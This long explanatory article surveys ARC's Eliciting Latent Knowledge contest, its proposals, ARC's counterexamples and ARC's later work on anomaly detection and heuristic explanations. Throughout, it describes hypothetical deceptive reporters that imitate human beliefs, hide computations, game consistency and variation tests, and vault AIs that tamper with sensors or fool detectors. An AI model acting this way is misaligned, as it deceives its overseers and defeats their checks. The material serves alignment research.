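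ARC suggested another counterexample. The generator starts by treating the person's answer as correct, which implies that nobody has secretly tampered with the camera. But sometimes it fills in tampering before it fills in the diamond. The tampering implies that the person was fooled, so a "yes" no longer leads the generator to put a diamond in the room. It can then produce the state of a robbed vault even after a "yes", so a robbed vault is no longer strong evidence against that answer.

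ARC thought this counterexample would work but admitted that it had not yet described it formally, and that the proposal seemed somewhat harder to defeat than the report's own penalty on reading the finished video. The entrant replied that the generator would gain nothing in training by behaving this way, but later withdrew the comment, and the exchange ended there.

### Small changes in the world

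Sam Marks is the only person ARC names as proposing that a reporter should be continuous, meaning that its answers should change only slightly when the world changes slightly. Suppose a robber repeatedly tries to block the camera with a screen that shows a film of the undisturbed diamond. The first attempt takes one second, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the tenth takes 1/512 of a second, or about two milliseconds. If the camera takes 300 frames a second, the ninth attempt is just too slow to fit between two frames, but the tenth can fit.

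The ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical, and the direct translator describes them in almost the same way. The human simulator's answer is that the diamond isn't in the room for the first nine attempts, but it abruptly changes at the tenth. This happens because the human simulator infers the state of the world from the video. Even if a small change in the world changes the video only slightly, that slight change can completely alter what a person infers from it.

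Christiano had been unable to define a small change without relying on human concepts. Developers could instead measure it inside the predictor, by looking for pairs of situations that produce nearly the same activations. They would then penalize the reporter if its answers about the two situations were very different. The questions could be about the positions and orientations of objects, which people expect to change smoothly.

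The breaker imagines a predictor that describes the world in sentences. One state contains "the screen is in front of the camera", and another contains "the screen is not in front of the camera". The two states count as close because they differ by a single word, but the direct translator has to give opposite answers for them. Under this penalty, the direct translator looks worse than a human simulator whose answers hardly change.

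Developers could train the predictor to learn a smoother representation, perhaps one in which the video, or the way the world develops over time, changes continuously with the activations. ARC was not sure that such a representation always exists. The world itself can also change abruptly. If a ball rolls towards the top of a ramp, a tiny difference in momentum can decide whether it goes over or rolls back, which makes a large difference to where it is a few seconds later. The direct translator has to report that difference, so a penalty on large jumps counts against it. ARC had neither seen nor found a definition of continuity under which the direct translator would reliably do better.

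This failure differs from steganography because some predictors make the honest reporter fail the test, so the breaker does not need an especially clever dishonest one.

### Matching how beliefs change

Scott Viteri also won a prize, though ARC does not name him under any of the seven strategies. His *Abstraction, Agents, and ELK* also compares neighbouring states, but looks at how each state leads to the next. Viteri wanted a function, F, that translates the machine's state m into a human state of belief. He knew that he could not learn F just by pairing machine states with the beliefs people usually have at the same time, because F would then ignore tampering that only the machine had detected.

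His alternative compares two routes to a belief about the next moment. In the first, the machine predicts what comes next and F translates the result. In the second, F translates the present state and the human model predicts from there. Call the resulting beliefs h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = F(Predict_M(m, o_M))

h₂ = Predict_H(F(m), o_H).

Here o_M and o_H are what the machine and the person observe. Training minimizes

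Dist(h₁, h₂) + λ |U(h₁) − U(h₂)|.

Dist counts how many steps of human prediction separate the two beliefs. U measures how much the person values each state, so mistakes about things people care about add a larger penalty, and λ sets the weight of that term.

Suppose a screen is hiding an empty pedestal and will fall down in a minute. If F translates this state as "the diamond is safe", the human model predicts that the diamond will stay visible, while the machine predicts an empty pedestal. The two routes give different predictions, so F does better by translating the state as "a screen is hiding an empty pedestal".

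This depends on the screen falling. ARC's contest rules also required entries to handle tampering that nothing will ever reveal. In that case "the diamond is safe" predicts every later observation correctly, so the two routes agree and the loss is zero. Viteri thought an adversary this sophisticated would put the person in a very different part of the space of possible beliefs, so F could still separate the cases, but he wrote that he was unsure. Christiano and colleagues had made the same objection to de Blanc's attempt to match two models by how their states change.

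Viteri found simpler failures himself. If the only states are "diamond" and "no diamond", and neither ever changes, a translation that swaps them fits as well as the correct one. He assumed that real states have too many connections to one another for a swap to fit this perfectly. He had also worried that F might translate everything as the heat death of the universe, in which nothing ever changes. But a person who believed that the universe had ended would change their mind on seeing the sun, so this translation has nonzero loss.

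He thought that when a person would be fooled, F would select whatever false belief led them to predict the next moment correctly, which he called a "white lie". Such a belief may be good enough for prediction, but ELK requires the truth about the diamond. Viteri planned to test the approach on cellular automata such as the Game of Life, using two models of different sophistication that receive only a summary of the cells.

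### Reading less of the predictor

ARC had already tried penalizing reporters that depend on the finished video, because the human simulator needs it and the direct translator does not. Several contestants found other ways to use this difference.

The simplest proposal was to penalize a reporter for the number of the predictor's variables it reads. Another was to train a reconstructor, a model that tries to predict parts of the video from the same activations the reporter reads. If the reconstructor succeeds, the reporter is penalized, because it has read enough to imitate a person watching the video. Other contestants wanted to make the reporter do much of its computation when it had seen only a small part of the predictor, or to give many reporters different random parts and hope that some would answer honestly.

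These ideas fail in different ways depending on who chooses the activations. If the reporter chooses them afresh for each video, the idea fails when the robber tampers first, as ARC's own penalty does. It may take fewer activations to show what people will believe than to show what is true. ARC said the argument against the reconstructor had the same structure but was not technically the same counterexample, so it was ambiguous whether the idea deserved a prize. Most entries also had other features that took more work to defeat.

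Developers could instead fix a small set of activations for each question in advance. In the Game of Life, these might be the cells in one region of the grid over a certain period. But a predictor need not keep its information in fixed places. It might keep a list of claims in an internal language, adding each claim when it infers it. The fate of the diamond might then be the 12th claim for one video and the 4,000th for another. A reporter that can read only a fixed part of the list cannot always answer honestly, so the developers have to let it choose which activations to read after all.

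Random selection fails if the human simulator needs far fewer activations than the direct translator. Suppose it needs 10 and the direct translator needs 1,000. If developers show each activation with a probability of 99.9%, a reporter has about a 37% chance of seeing all 1,000 and about a 99% chance of seeing the other 10, so almost every selection that allows direct translation also allows human simulation. If they lower the probability to 90%, the chance of seeing all 1,000 falls far below one in a trillion. ARC thought that making the selections less random might help somewhat, but it expected the same counterexamples to apply.

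### Compressing what the reporter sees

ARC credits Jermyn and Schiefer, and the anonymous "P", with a strategy in which a separate model, the compressor, controls what the reporter can read. The compressor turns the predictor's state into a much shorter summary, Z, which must contain enough information to answer a large set of questions, S. Developers either make Z as short as possible or penalize the compressor if another model can reconstruct the video from Z. The hope is that Z will include the diamond's location but omit the details of the video that a reporter would need to work out what a person would believe.

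The breaker replies that the compressor can do the human simulation before it writes the summary. The compressor has access to the predictor's full state, including the coming video, so it can work out the probability a person would assign to each possible set of answers to S and use those probabilities to encode the answers as briefly as possible. In the best possible code, a set with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so a set that the person gives a 1/8 chance takes three bits.

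For the flawless robbery, Z would contain a short code for "the diamond is on its pedestal, the camera works and nobody is in the room", which the reporter only has to decode. Nobody can reconstruct the flicker of the lights or the shadows on the wall from Z, so the compressor passes that test as well. It even does better than an honest compressor, because it leaves out everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people.

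However, finding this code may be impossibly slow. The most direct method lists every possible set of answers, and 40 yes-or-no questions have more than a trillion. ARC conceded that it wasn't clear whether the counterexample was computationally feasible, and that compression "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder". In some settings, tricks can approximate the best code with little computation, so ARC had to assume that one of these settings applied. It expected the best compressor in practice to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

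That makes this one of the weaker counterexamples. It defeats the strategy under ARC's rules but does not rule out that direct translation is often the least demanding good way to compress.

### Changing one fact and watching the rest

Abram Demski's strategy tests whether the reporter's answers correspond to causes inside the predictor. The strategy is easiest to picture when the predictor is a Bayes net.

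1. A person questions the reporter about a situation and then asks what would follow if one answer were different. For example, what if the robber had cut the power?
2. The developers find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter say that the robber cut the power.
3. They recalculate everything in the predictor that depends on whatever they changed.
4. The reporter answers further questions about the new state, and a person judges whether the answers are plausible together.

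With the direct translator, the change should affect the part of the predictor that represents the power supply. The lights then go out, the electric lock fails, and the new answers make sense. The human simulator gets its answers from the predicted video, which comes at the end of the calculation. A change there could make it report a power cut without affecting the lock.

The right change is easier to find if each answer depends on a fixed set of variables, but the predictor with the growing list of claims shows that this isn't always the case. In such cases, developers could look for the change that alters the fewest activations, wherever they are, though a dishonest reporter can prepare an easy change for them to find.

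The reporter could monitor one part of the predictor, which ARC calls the signal. As long as the signal looks normal, the reporter answers as a person would. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded instruction, such as "suppose the robber cut the power". It then gives the answers that a person who saw the original video would give under that supposition.

The search alters the signal because that takes fewer changes than giving the predictor a plausible new history. The reporter's further answers then match what a person would consider plausible. But the predictor still represents a vault with the power on, and the test measures only how well the reporter can model a power cut as a person would understand it.

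### Growing up with the predictor

ARC credits Shiller, Barnes and Thomas, and Patel with a strategy for building a translator for a huge, unfamiliar predictor in stages. Developers train a series of predictors, M₁, M₂ and so on up to M_N, each slightly more complex than the last. Each has its own reporter, from R₁ to R_N. Training requires each reporter to be a simple modification of the one before, but the final reporter doesn't have to be simple.

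For the first predictor, direct translation may well be the simplest way to answer, so R₁ is likely to be honest. Each later reporter then needs only a small adjustment to remain honest, whereas switching to human simulation would require adding a whole model of how a human sees the world at once. If the steps are small enough, staying honest should always require the smaller change. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will remain honest because dishonesty would require a larger change.

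The counterexample is a predictor that gradually adopts a second method of prediction. In the Game of Life, one predictor could track individual cells and another could track moving objects, with no obvious halfway point between them. A predictor can still move smoothly from one method to the other by averaging their forecasts, giving the new method a weight of 1% at first and more later.

The predictor's forecasts change gradually, but an honest reporter needs a complete new translation to read the new method's results as soon as the method appears. Suppose that translation takes 5,000 bits and a human simulator takes 2,000. Training then adds the human simulator for the new method and keeps the honest translation for the old one. The reporter may answer truthfully about a robbery that the predictor represents in the old way and answer as a person would about one that it represents in the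 new way, and the owners can't tell which kind of answer they are getting.

A good reply is that the predictor may need to connect its two methods. It might simulate most of the grid as objects but switch to simulating cells wherever something important is happening, so it would have to translate between the two internally. A reporter could perhaps use that translation to adapt step by step. ARC answered that in the cases it was worried about, translation is more complicated than either method of prediction. A predictor with a limited number of bits available might then improve its forecasts more by refining the new method than by learning to translate.

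This counterexample also bears on Christiano's argument to Soares that a reporter could be kept up to date after each small step of training. An honest update exists when the new method appears, so this is not the case Christiano asked Soares to describe, in which an honest update is impossible. But training may produce a dishonest update because it is smaller, even though the predictor has hardly changed.

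One commenter suggested translating between neighbouring predictors instead of directly into human terms. One model would express the state of M_N in terms of M_{N−1}, another would translate that into terms of M_{N−2}, and so on down to M₁, which has an honest reporter. A dishonest translator could still simulate the previous predictor instead of translating, but there would be less to gain because the two predictors would be nearly equally complicated. The commenter noted that the approach might still fail if extra complexity brings no benefit for many steps and then suddenly does, because simulating an earlier predictor could then be easier than translating.

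### Putting the human model to work

The last prize-winning strategy tries to reduce the predictor's work through honest reporting. Partway through the predictor's calculation, the reporter translates the predictor's state into human terms and passes this description to another AI system, the human-inference engine. The engine reasons with human concepts but may do so far better than any person. The reporter then translates the engine's conclusions back into the predictor's terms, and the predictor uses them to finish its forecast.

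If the reporter honestly describes a robber approaching the pedestal, the engine can work out what the robber will probably do next, so the predictor no longer has to. A human simulator doesn't save any computation this way, because it has to carry out the human reasoning itself before it can give the engine a description.

But the predictor may have a better use for the engine than predicting what robbers will do. Suppose it needs the result of a long calculation, C. The reporter could describe an imaginary vault where a computer is running C and the door will open only if the result is even. The engine has to do the calculation to predict whether the door will open, and the predictor then uses the result and discards the rest of the scenario.

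If the predictor could choose any calculation and the engine spent nearly all its time on it, this would be almost the best possible use of the engine. The strategy rewards a description for being useful, and the engine can do useful work on a made-up problem. Training for efficiency would therefore favour this approach over an honest description, even though the human-language account of the vault would have almost nothing to do with what was happening there.

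### What the counterexamples have in common

Several of these counterexamples start with the human simulator and give it a trick to pass the new test. It encodes messages in uncheckable answers, for instance, or watches for a signal. If training also penalizes complexity or computation time, the dishonest reporter wins whenever

cost of human simulation + cost of the trick < cost of direct translation.

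The difficulty of cheating a test depends mainly on how people think and how hard the trick is to carry out. The difficulty of honest translation has no upper limit, because the Alignment Research Center's contest rules allow an arbitrarily large mismatch between the predictor's concepts and human ones. A test that makes dishonesty harder by only a fixed amount will therefore always fail for some predictor. To pass, a strategy needs a test that becomes harder to cheat at least as fast as translation becomes harder to do. Compression and the consistency requirements on an auxiliary model's answers came closest, since to defeat them ARC had to assume, without showing it in general, that an easy trick existed.

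Proposals that require the reporter to be continuous, or to read only a fixed set of activations, fail for a different reason. An honest reporter fails the first test if the predictor represents its knowledge in sentences, and fails the second if the predictor stores facts wherever there is room. The predictor's owners might therefore reject the honest reporter they wanted.

The commenter throwaway8238 argued that nobody can make progress on ELK without explicitly relaxing some of its assumptions, and that most of the prize-winning families do so. The inequality supports much of that complaint, but relaxing the assumption about complexity or time does not by itself make these strategies valuable. If direct translation is simpler or faster than human simulation, a plain penalty on complexity or time already selects it. Tests that make dishonesty more demanding matter only when translation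 is more demanding than human simulation alone but less demanding than human simulation with the trick. Nobody in the contest had a way to measure how often real predictors would fall within that range.

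## Which other proposals were considered, and why did they fail?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) answered some proposals before the contest began, and others earned only an honourable mention or nothing. Around New Year 2022, ARC replied to ideas from David Dalrymple, Rohin Shah, Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. ARC claimed only that the failures it described were possible, and doubted that anyone had expected these ideas to survive every counterexample.

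When the contest opened, the Alignment Research Center gave retroactive prizes of $5,000 to Dalrymple, $3,000 to Kumar and $2,000 to Maxwell. Yonadav Shavit received $1,000 for his own proposal.

### Sensors that the predictor hasn't seen

Maxwell suggested installing a second sensor on a separate circuit and leaving it out of the predictor's training. If a plan fools the camera but the hidden sensor shows an empty pedestal, the person labeling the data sees both readings and records that the diamond is gone. A reporter that imitates someone watching only the camera therefore gets the answer wrong.

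The breaker replies with a human simulator that predicts every sensor's readings, then answers as a person who had seen them all would. It may need little computation to find the hidden sensor, either by noticing it or by learning where the owners have hidden sensors before. If it can't tell whether a sensor exists, it can work out what the sensor would show and assume that a person has seen the result. Maxwell had noticed part of this danger himself. If the owners keep looking at the hidden sensor while they improve their method, they may end up with a system that takes the sensor into account.

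He also proposed moving one camera around at random and recording its position and direction each time as six numbers. A model would learn to predict what the camera records from any position. The owners could then ask the model for views from thousands of cameras they had never installed, and a thief would find it hard to fake every view. Shah had privately suggested much the same idea to ARC, along with a counterexample.

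In training, however, every description belongs to a camera that someone installed. A model that has learned where the cameras are may treat a description of a non-existent camera as evidence that something odd has happened to the data, such as a typo, and predict what would follow from that. To give the intended answer, it would have to make predictions about a world that contradicts what it has learned about the real one, which no training question required. ARC thought the first behaviour could well be more natural.

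Maxwell took the idea further by describing sensors in ordinary language, including some that nobody knows how to build. One would measure the probability that the vault's AI system assigns to the diamond being there. He wondered whether this merely moved the ELK problem somewhere else. ARC expected a model to behave even worse with such sensors, since it would know that no person could have built them.

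Even a perfect set of imaginary cameras might not help. The vault's AI system could secretly build tiny machines that replace everything in the room with copies. If someone broke an egg, the machines would make the sound of a cracking shell and produce a yolk. In a less exotic case, the system could look for sensors and tamper with each one it finds. It would have tampered with an extra camera too, so a model that predicts a false picture from that camera is correctly predicting what the camera would have shown.

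### Experiments after the fact

Maxwell next proposed searching for a sensor that would change a person's mind. For example, a pressure sensor might show that a visitor left the vault heavier by exactly the weight of the diamond. He worried that an exotic sensor might change someone's mind by manipulating them, so he suggested using only simple types. ARC considered this very similar to the core idea in Dalrymple's and Kumar's proposals.

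The search can go beyond sensors that the owners install in advance. If they believe the diamond is safe, they could ask another AI system to design an experiment that would prove them wrong. It might teach them to build an X-ray machine that shows that the room is empty.

An experiment to detect tampering fails if the tampering has also corrupted whatever records the experiment or carries it out. One response is to run the experiment through the sensors and actuators that the vault's AI system depends on, because disabling them would disable the system too. But by then the system may be acting through other tools or copies of itself. It could also alter the video to look normal to people while still carrying the information the system needs. In some situations, the system might have reason to tamper even if this left it less able to act.

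When asked to show that something is wrong, the assistant could also use the experiment itself to tamper with a working camera until the picture looked alarming. If it can do this in any vault, the owners can't tell from an alarming result whether anyone had tampered beforehand. They could allow only experiments they fully understand, but then they would be relying on human ingenuity to outwit a very capable manipulator.

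They might instead count steps, on the theory that exposing old tampering should take fewer steps than faking evidence of it from scratch. Alignment Research Center researchers described a case where this fails. Suppose that after 10N + 100 steps of tampering, it takes N steps to undo the tampering and reveal it. When N is 10, the owners can still easily tell a tampered vault from an untouched one. The system tampers for 200 steps and exposing it takes only 10, while an untouched vault needs at least 100 steps before anything looks wrong.

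With N = 200, the system tampers for 2,100 steps and exposing it takes 200, so the most thoroughly corrupted vault looks safer than an untouched one. ARC said the problem arises at 1,100 steps of tampering, but by its own formula exposure then takes 100 steps, about as many as faking it. The argument works only if the system tampers for longer, and a search for plans that pass the test would favour longer tampering.

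### Catching hidden tampering by its resemblance to the obvious kind

Someone who wants to fake a video has to choose what it will show. A slightly different choice might show something physically impossible, and anyone could then see that the video was fake. The owners could therefore reject a plan if a small change to it produced obvious tampering, even without knowing how the original plan worked.

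To defeat this, the breaker needs a plan that stops working when anyone changes it. ARC's extreme example uses a hash, a short code calculated from a longer piece of data that almost always changes if the data change. The vault's AI system begins by installing a device that cuts power to its motors unless its next 50,000 actions have a particular hash. Changing action 34,279 might otherwise have put an elephant on the screen, but now it cuts the power, so no tampering takes place and the altered plan looks harmless.

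It's hard to see why a system would do this by accident. ARC thought a chaotic environment could have a similar effect, because changing what the system does at step 17 might rule out what it had planned for step 140. The obvious and hidden versions would then need different actions from the start, although the system might still treat them as the same plan. Such plans may be rare, but they will be among those left if the owners reject every kind of tampering they can recognise.

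### Rewarding answers that vary

Two families of proposals in the contest results earned only honourable mentions. One relies on the human simulator giving the same answer about an untouched vault and a flawless robbery, while the direct translator gives different answers. Developers could therefore reward a reporter if its answers are hard to predict, or if they change when the predictor's internal state changes.

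The Alignment Research Center replied that a human simulator could use the predictor's state as a random seed, a number that a program uses to make arbitrary choices. The simulator would work out which possible worlds fit the video and how likely a person would consider each one. It would then use the seed to pick one of those worlds and answer as if that world were real.

In a made-up example, 100 plans all lead to the same video, which ends with a visitor standing in front of the pedestal. A person who watches it gives an 80% chance that the diamond is still there. The diamond is there in 95 cases and gone in five, and the predictor's state contains the information about which cases are which. The reporter uses that state as a seed by reading the last two digits of a number inside the predictor that is unrelated to the diamond. It answers "no, the diamond is gone" if the digits fall between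 00 and 19, and "yes" otherwise.

Developers can measure in bits how varied a reporter's answers are. A reporter that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that answers "yes" half the time scores 1.

| Reporter | "Yes" | "No" | Variation | Thefts reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 100 | 0 | 0 bits | 0 of 5 |
| Direct translator | 95 | 5 | 0.29 bits | 5 of 5 |
| Human simulator with a random seed | About 80 | About 20 | 0.72 bits | About 1 of 5 |

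The reporter with the random seed wins easily, although about 19 of its 20 warnings are false alarms. It also passes a sensitivity test, since a tiny change in the digits can reverse its answer. Training on labels won't correct it, because people are too unsure about this video to label it. When a video settles the question, the answer is the same in nearly every world that fits the video, so the reporter matches the label.

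The trick is weaker where people are confidently wrong. After a flawless robbery, a person would think the diamond is safe in nearly every possible world, so the seed seldom makes the reporter answer "no". The reporter can earn its reward only if it is asked plenty of questions that the video leaves open, such as what the visitor has in their bag.

Reading a few digits makes human simulation only slightly more demanding, so ARC needed no new assumption to defeat these entries. The best of them therefore received honourable mentions, while the related idea of rewarding answers that help another AI system won prizes.

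### Looking for a hidden model of people

A human simulator has to do much the same reasoning as a person, so another group of entrants looked for signs of that reasoning inside the reporter. Developers could train a second model to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's activations, and penalize the reporter if the second model succeeds. They could also measure how much they must change the reporter to make it predict people well, or compare its structure with that of a model known to predict people well.

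The test has to use something other than the answers people give in training, such as what people would guess when they are unsure, or how unsure they would say they were. The training answers are true, so an honest reporter predicts them too.

One entrant proposed openly training a human simulator, then training a detector to predict the simulator's activations from the reporter's. The reporter would learn to give the detector as little information as possible. The entrant accepted that a dishonest reporter could disguise its answers, and perhaps its parameters, but thought it would struggle to hide a simulation while running one.

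ARC's counterexample is a human simulator with scrambled workings. The scrambling could be done by indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique that cryptographers widely consider plausible. In ARC's account, people could run a reporter scrambled this way but couldn't adapt it to do essentially anything else. Unscrambling it might be harder than building a new model of people from scratch, so having the reporter wouldn't help the second model. ARC thought much simpler scrambling would defeat each of the actual entries.

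Scrambling makes the reporter more complicated, but under the contest rules direct translation can be even more complicated. If simulation takes 2,000 bits and scrambling multiplies this by ten, the scrambled reporter takes 20,000 bits, far fewer than a translation that takes a million. ARC gave no argument that gradient descent would find such a reporter, though the penalty would reward any step towards concealment.

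A human simulator can escape the ELK report's penalty on working with many predictors by checking which predictor it is attached to. Two entries tried to fix this by also penalizing a reporter that developers could easily change to work with other predictors, for instance by removing the check. Scrambling the reporter defeats both entries, because removing the check may then be as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch.

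### Ideas that won nothing

Some entrants wanted to train on a series of increasingly careful human judgements, in the hope that the model would continue the series to the truth. But the model might instead imitate a judge only somewhat better than any in the training data, who could still miss some tampering. Developers could number the judges and require the model to reproduce each one's mistakes. But if they then asked for judge number one million, the model might treat the number as an accidental entry, much as it might treat a reference to a camera that doesn't exist.

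Others suggested training in simulated worlds, where the developers know exactly what has happened. ARC doubted that anyone could build enough realistic simulations. A predictor trained only in simulations would probably perform worse than its competitors. If the predictor also trained on the real world, a reporter that was honest in simulations might not be honest outside them. AI systems might one day learn to produce better simulations, but the developers would then have to get honest answers about what was happening inside them.

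One proposal was to reward answers that help a person predict future video, but this favours the human simulator. Suppose someone has replaced the camera feed with one that will show a diamond for the next hour. A person told "the diamond is safe" will predict the video correctly, but a person told only "the diamond is gone" may expect an empty pedestal.

Training many reporters and keeping those that agree with one another also fails to help. If most are human simulators, they will agree on the same false answers, and an honest reporter will be discarded for disagreeing.

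### Forcing the AI system to use human concepts

In the contest thread, one commenter proposed avoiding the mismatch in concepts altogether. Developers would give the predictor a higher score if people studying its network could recognise familiar concepts in it. For example, a network with recognisable neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would score higher than one that nobody could interpret.

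ARC replied that this conflicted with its requirement that a solution keep the AI competitive, because forcing the predictor to use human concepts might make it perform worse. The commenter asked why the same objection didn't rule out every other proposal too, since they all push the reporter away from fast, simple human simulation and towards something slower.

In practice, ARC expected proposals to leave the predictor's training alone, because changing the reporter had much smaller drawbacks. Changing how the predictor learns could make it worse at everything the developers wanted it for. ARC hoped that training a reporter would cost perhaps 10% as much as training the predictor, so doubling the reporter's cost would add only about 9% to the total training cost.

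Scoring a network on how interesting its neurons are may also produce neurons that look interesting but do nothing. Developers would have to require that the neurons actually contribute to the predictions, and ARC knew of no definition that would ensure this. To satisfy the breaker, they would also have to show that every incomprehensible predictor has an understandable counterpart that behaves the same way and is about as simple.

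Another reader asked for a method, however expensive, that would work for AI systems of any ability. ARC didn't have one, and guessed that finding one would be most of the way to a solution.

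## What did ARC do with the problem after the contest?

Christiano had given a 25% chance of major progress on ELK within a year of the report. In November 2022 ARC released *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper on what ARC called "an open problem currently central to our approach" to ELK. When the year ended, ARC had a new direction but was not close to a solution and could not clearly explain why the problem was hard. This is little reason to doubt Christiano's judgement, since he had thought major progress unlikely. His other forecast, a 50% chance that ELK has a worst-case solution, remains unresolved because nobody has found one or shown that none can exist.

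### Asking for the reason

The new direction grew out of the idea that had most excited ARC's researchers. A human simulator might adjust its answers until they looked consistent, so Christiano and colleagues wanted to ask why a reporter's answers were consistent.

Suppose a reporter says that a robber has left with the diamond and that the pedestal is empty. Both kinds of reporter could give these consistent answers. The direct translator would be translating two facts that are linked in the predictor's model of the world, while the human simulator would be giving the answers of a person who believes in the theft and so expects an empty pedestal. If developers could tell which reason explained the consistency, they could penalize the human simulator even if its answers looked perfect.

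ARC would need a definition of a reason that a computer could apply to a network no person understands. It later described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network works internally, with formal verification, which proves that a program behaves as intended. A full proof is usually impractical for a large network, so ARC looked for something weaker than a proof that would still count as an explanation.

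### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians often estimate a quantity by assuming two things are unrelated until someone points out a connection. Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, are a standard example. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but mathematicians generally accept a simple argument that there are.

Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If the chance that n + 2 is prime had nothing to do with whether n is, the chance that both are prime would be

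1/13.8 × 1/13.8 ≈ 1/190,

which gives about 525 pairs among 100,000 numbers. But there is a connection. Every large prime is odd, so if n is prime then n + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to 1,050. Multiples of 3 then bring it down. When n is prime, n + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time instead of the usual third, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4 and leaves about 790. Making the same correction for 5, 7 and every larger prime brings it to about 690.

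None of these steps is a proof, and each new argument can change the estimate. ARC wanted a general algorithm that would take a calculation and a set of such arguments and return the best estimate the arguments support. The calculation could be a neural network, in which case the arguments would explain its behaviour.

ARC's hope depends on the "no-coincidence principle", which holds that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than a statement of the fact. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, finds this dubious but somewhat plausible. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he notes that mathematicians have a formal language for proofs but have never had one for heuristic arguments. He thinks creating one would be revolutionary, and that ARC's attempts hadn't got very far.

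### Explaining the vault's video

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies explanations to the diamond in the vault. The owners start with many situations in which they are confident that nobody has tampered with anything. An algorithm finds an explanation for why the predictor forecasts a diamond in these situations, then checks whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast for each new plan.

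Suppose the vault has two cameras, and each shows the diamond in 95% of the trusted situations. If the two pictures were unrelated, they would disagree about 9.5% of the time. The predictor almost never forecasts a disagreement, because part of its calculation tracks the diamond and both pictures depend on that part.

Now the AI system proposes a plan in which a robber takes the diamond and both cameras receive a false feed. The pictures still agree, but their agreement now comes from the part of the calculation that tracks the feed rather than the part that tracks the diamond. The detector flags the plan as an anomaly, and the owners reject it.

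Nobody has to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, and ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read the explanations. This would avoid the mismatch that made its earlier strategies fail. The owners would learn only that the picture had an unusual cause, though, which is less than an honest reporter would tell them.

An unusual cause may also be harmless. Matolcsi imagines a robber sending a swarm of tiny machines to snatch the diamond, and an AI system building its own swarm to shoot them down, so the diamond drops back into place. If the trusted situations included no such machines, the detector might flag this legitimate defence. Matolcsi feared false alarms whenever a robber used a slightly different drill, while his colleagues expected them only in stranger cases, and they had no algorithm that could settle the question.

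ARC proposed to tell the two cases apart by looking for the inconsistencies that half-finished tampering can leave. If half of an honest system's actions are missing, the robber may get the diamond, but both cameras will show an empty pedestal. If half of a tampering plan is missing, one camera may show the diamond while the other doesn't. This method fails when the robber is also trying to alter the cameras, and ARC had no answer to this problem. An honest system that took only half of its actions might then protect one camera and not the other, so the owners would reject a good plan.

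The difficulty also arises with real language models. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found no detector that worked across all the models and tasks they tried.

### Estimating rare disasters

In October 2024, Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) explained how ARC's separate projects were meant to contribute to intent alignment. By then ARC had another use for explanations, estimating how often a model would do something too rare to show up in tests.

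ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes how this could help. Developers build a catastrophe detector, perhaps from many copies of a language model that investigate each output at length. They search for inputs that make a catastrophe likely while training the model to make catastrophes rare on those inputs. At each step they need to know the current probability of a catastrophe.

The obvious method is to run the model on random inputs and count, but this is hopeless when the probability is tiny. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If an explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the probability is

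10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Finding this by counting would take roughly a billion billion runs. With the explanation, the developers only have to estimate each condition separately, which takes about 3 million runs.

ARC tried this kind of estimation on language models. According to a summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that used the models' internal workings did better than plain sampling but worse than other approaches. The team then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks.

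Even a perfect estimate of how often the detector would raise an alarm would leave the original problem partly unsolved. ARC acknowledges that a model cleverer than the detector could learn to fool it, and a robbery that the detector can't recognise would count as a success. ARC plans to address this weakness in other ways.

### What needs an explanation?

Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because those words appeared together in its training data. The full reason lies in American political history, which nobody expects to find in the network, so an explanation should take the pairing as given. But if an explanation may also take as given that a model behaves well when asked to, it can't reveal a model that behaves well only to gain power later.

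ARC's answer at the time was to give the search for explanations a limited budget and use it on whatever mattered most. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could define what mattered. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth but has never connected the two. An explanation that derived both from gravity would be better by most standards, but a search that rewarded it could use its whole budget on physics the model doesn't know and never reach the part of the model that plans a deception.

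A model that uses outside tools raises a similar difficulty. To explain why it solves problems correctly with a calculator, one also has to explain why the calculator works. ARC wanted the explanation to contain as much information as the model has about such things, but Matolcsi never understood how to make this precise.

In a 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had returned to ARC said that its position had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system. In chess, for example, it should be possible to calculate how much losing a queen hurts a program's chances against a particular opponent, instead of accepting this as an empirical fact. ARC accepts only facts about data from the outside world as starting points, such as "Obama" following "Barack", and prefers the simplest ones. "This model always behaves well" wouldn't qualify, because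 stating it exactly takes about as much information as describing the model.

The reply also drops the need to decide what matters most. ARC now imagines one explanation, roughly as large as the network, that would help answer almost any question about it. This removes much of the difficulty Matolcsi described, but it requires a far more complete explanation than before. Separating facts about the data from facts about the model's reasoning also remains unfinished.

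### Competing with sampling

Until 2025 ARC had no standard for deciding when an explanation was good enough. It then adopted the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that, with a suitable explanation, one can estimate a network's average output at least as well as by running it on random inputs. If sampling uses N inputs, the estimator must take about the same time and satisfy

squared error ≤ variance of the outputs / N.

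For a network that answers 0 or 1 equally often, averaging 10,000 samples typically gives an estimate within about 0.005 of the true average. The estimator has to match that accuracy without assuming that the inputs it hasn't checked resemble the ones it has. ARC calls such an estimator "mechanistic", though ARC has no formal definition of the word.

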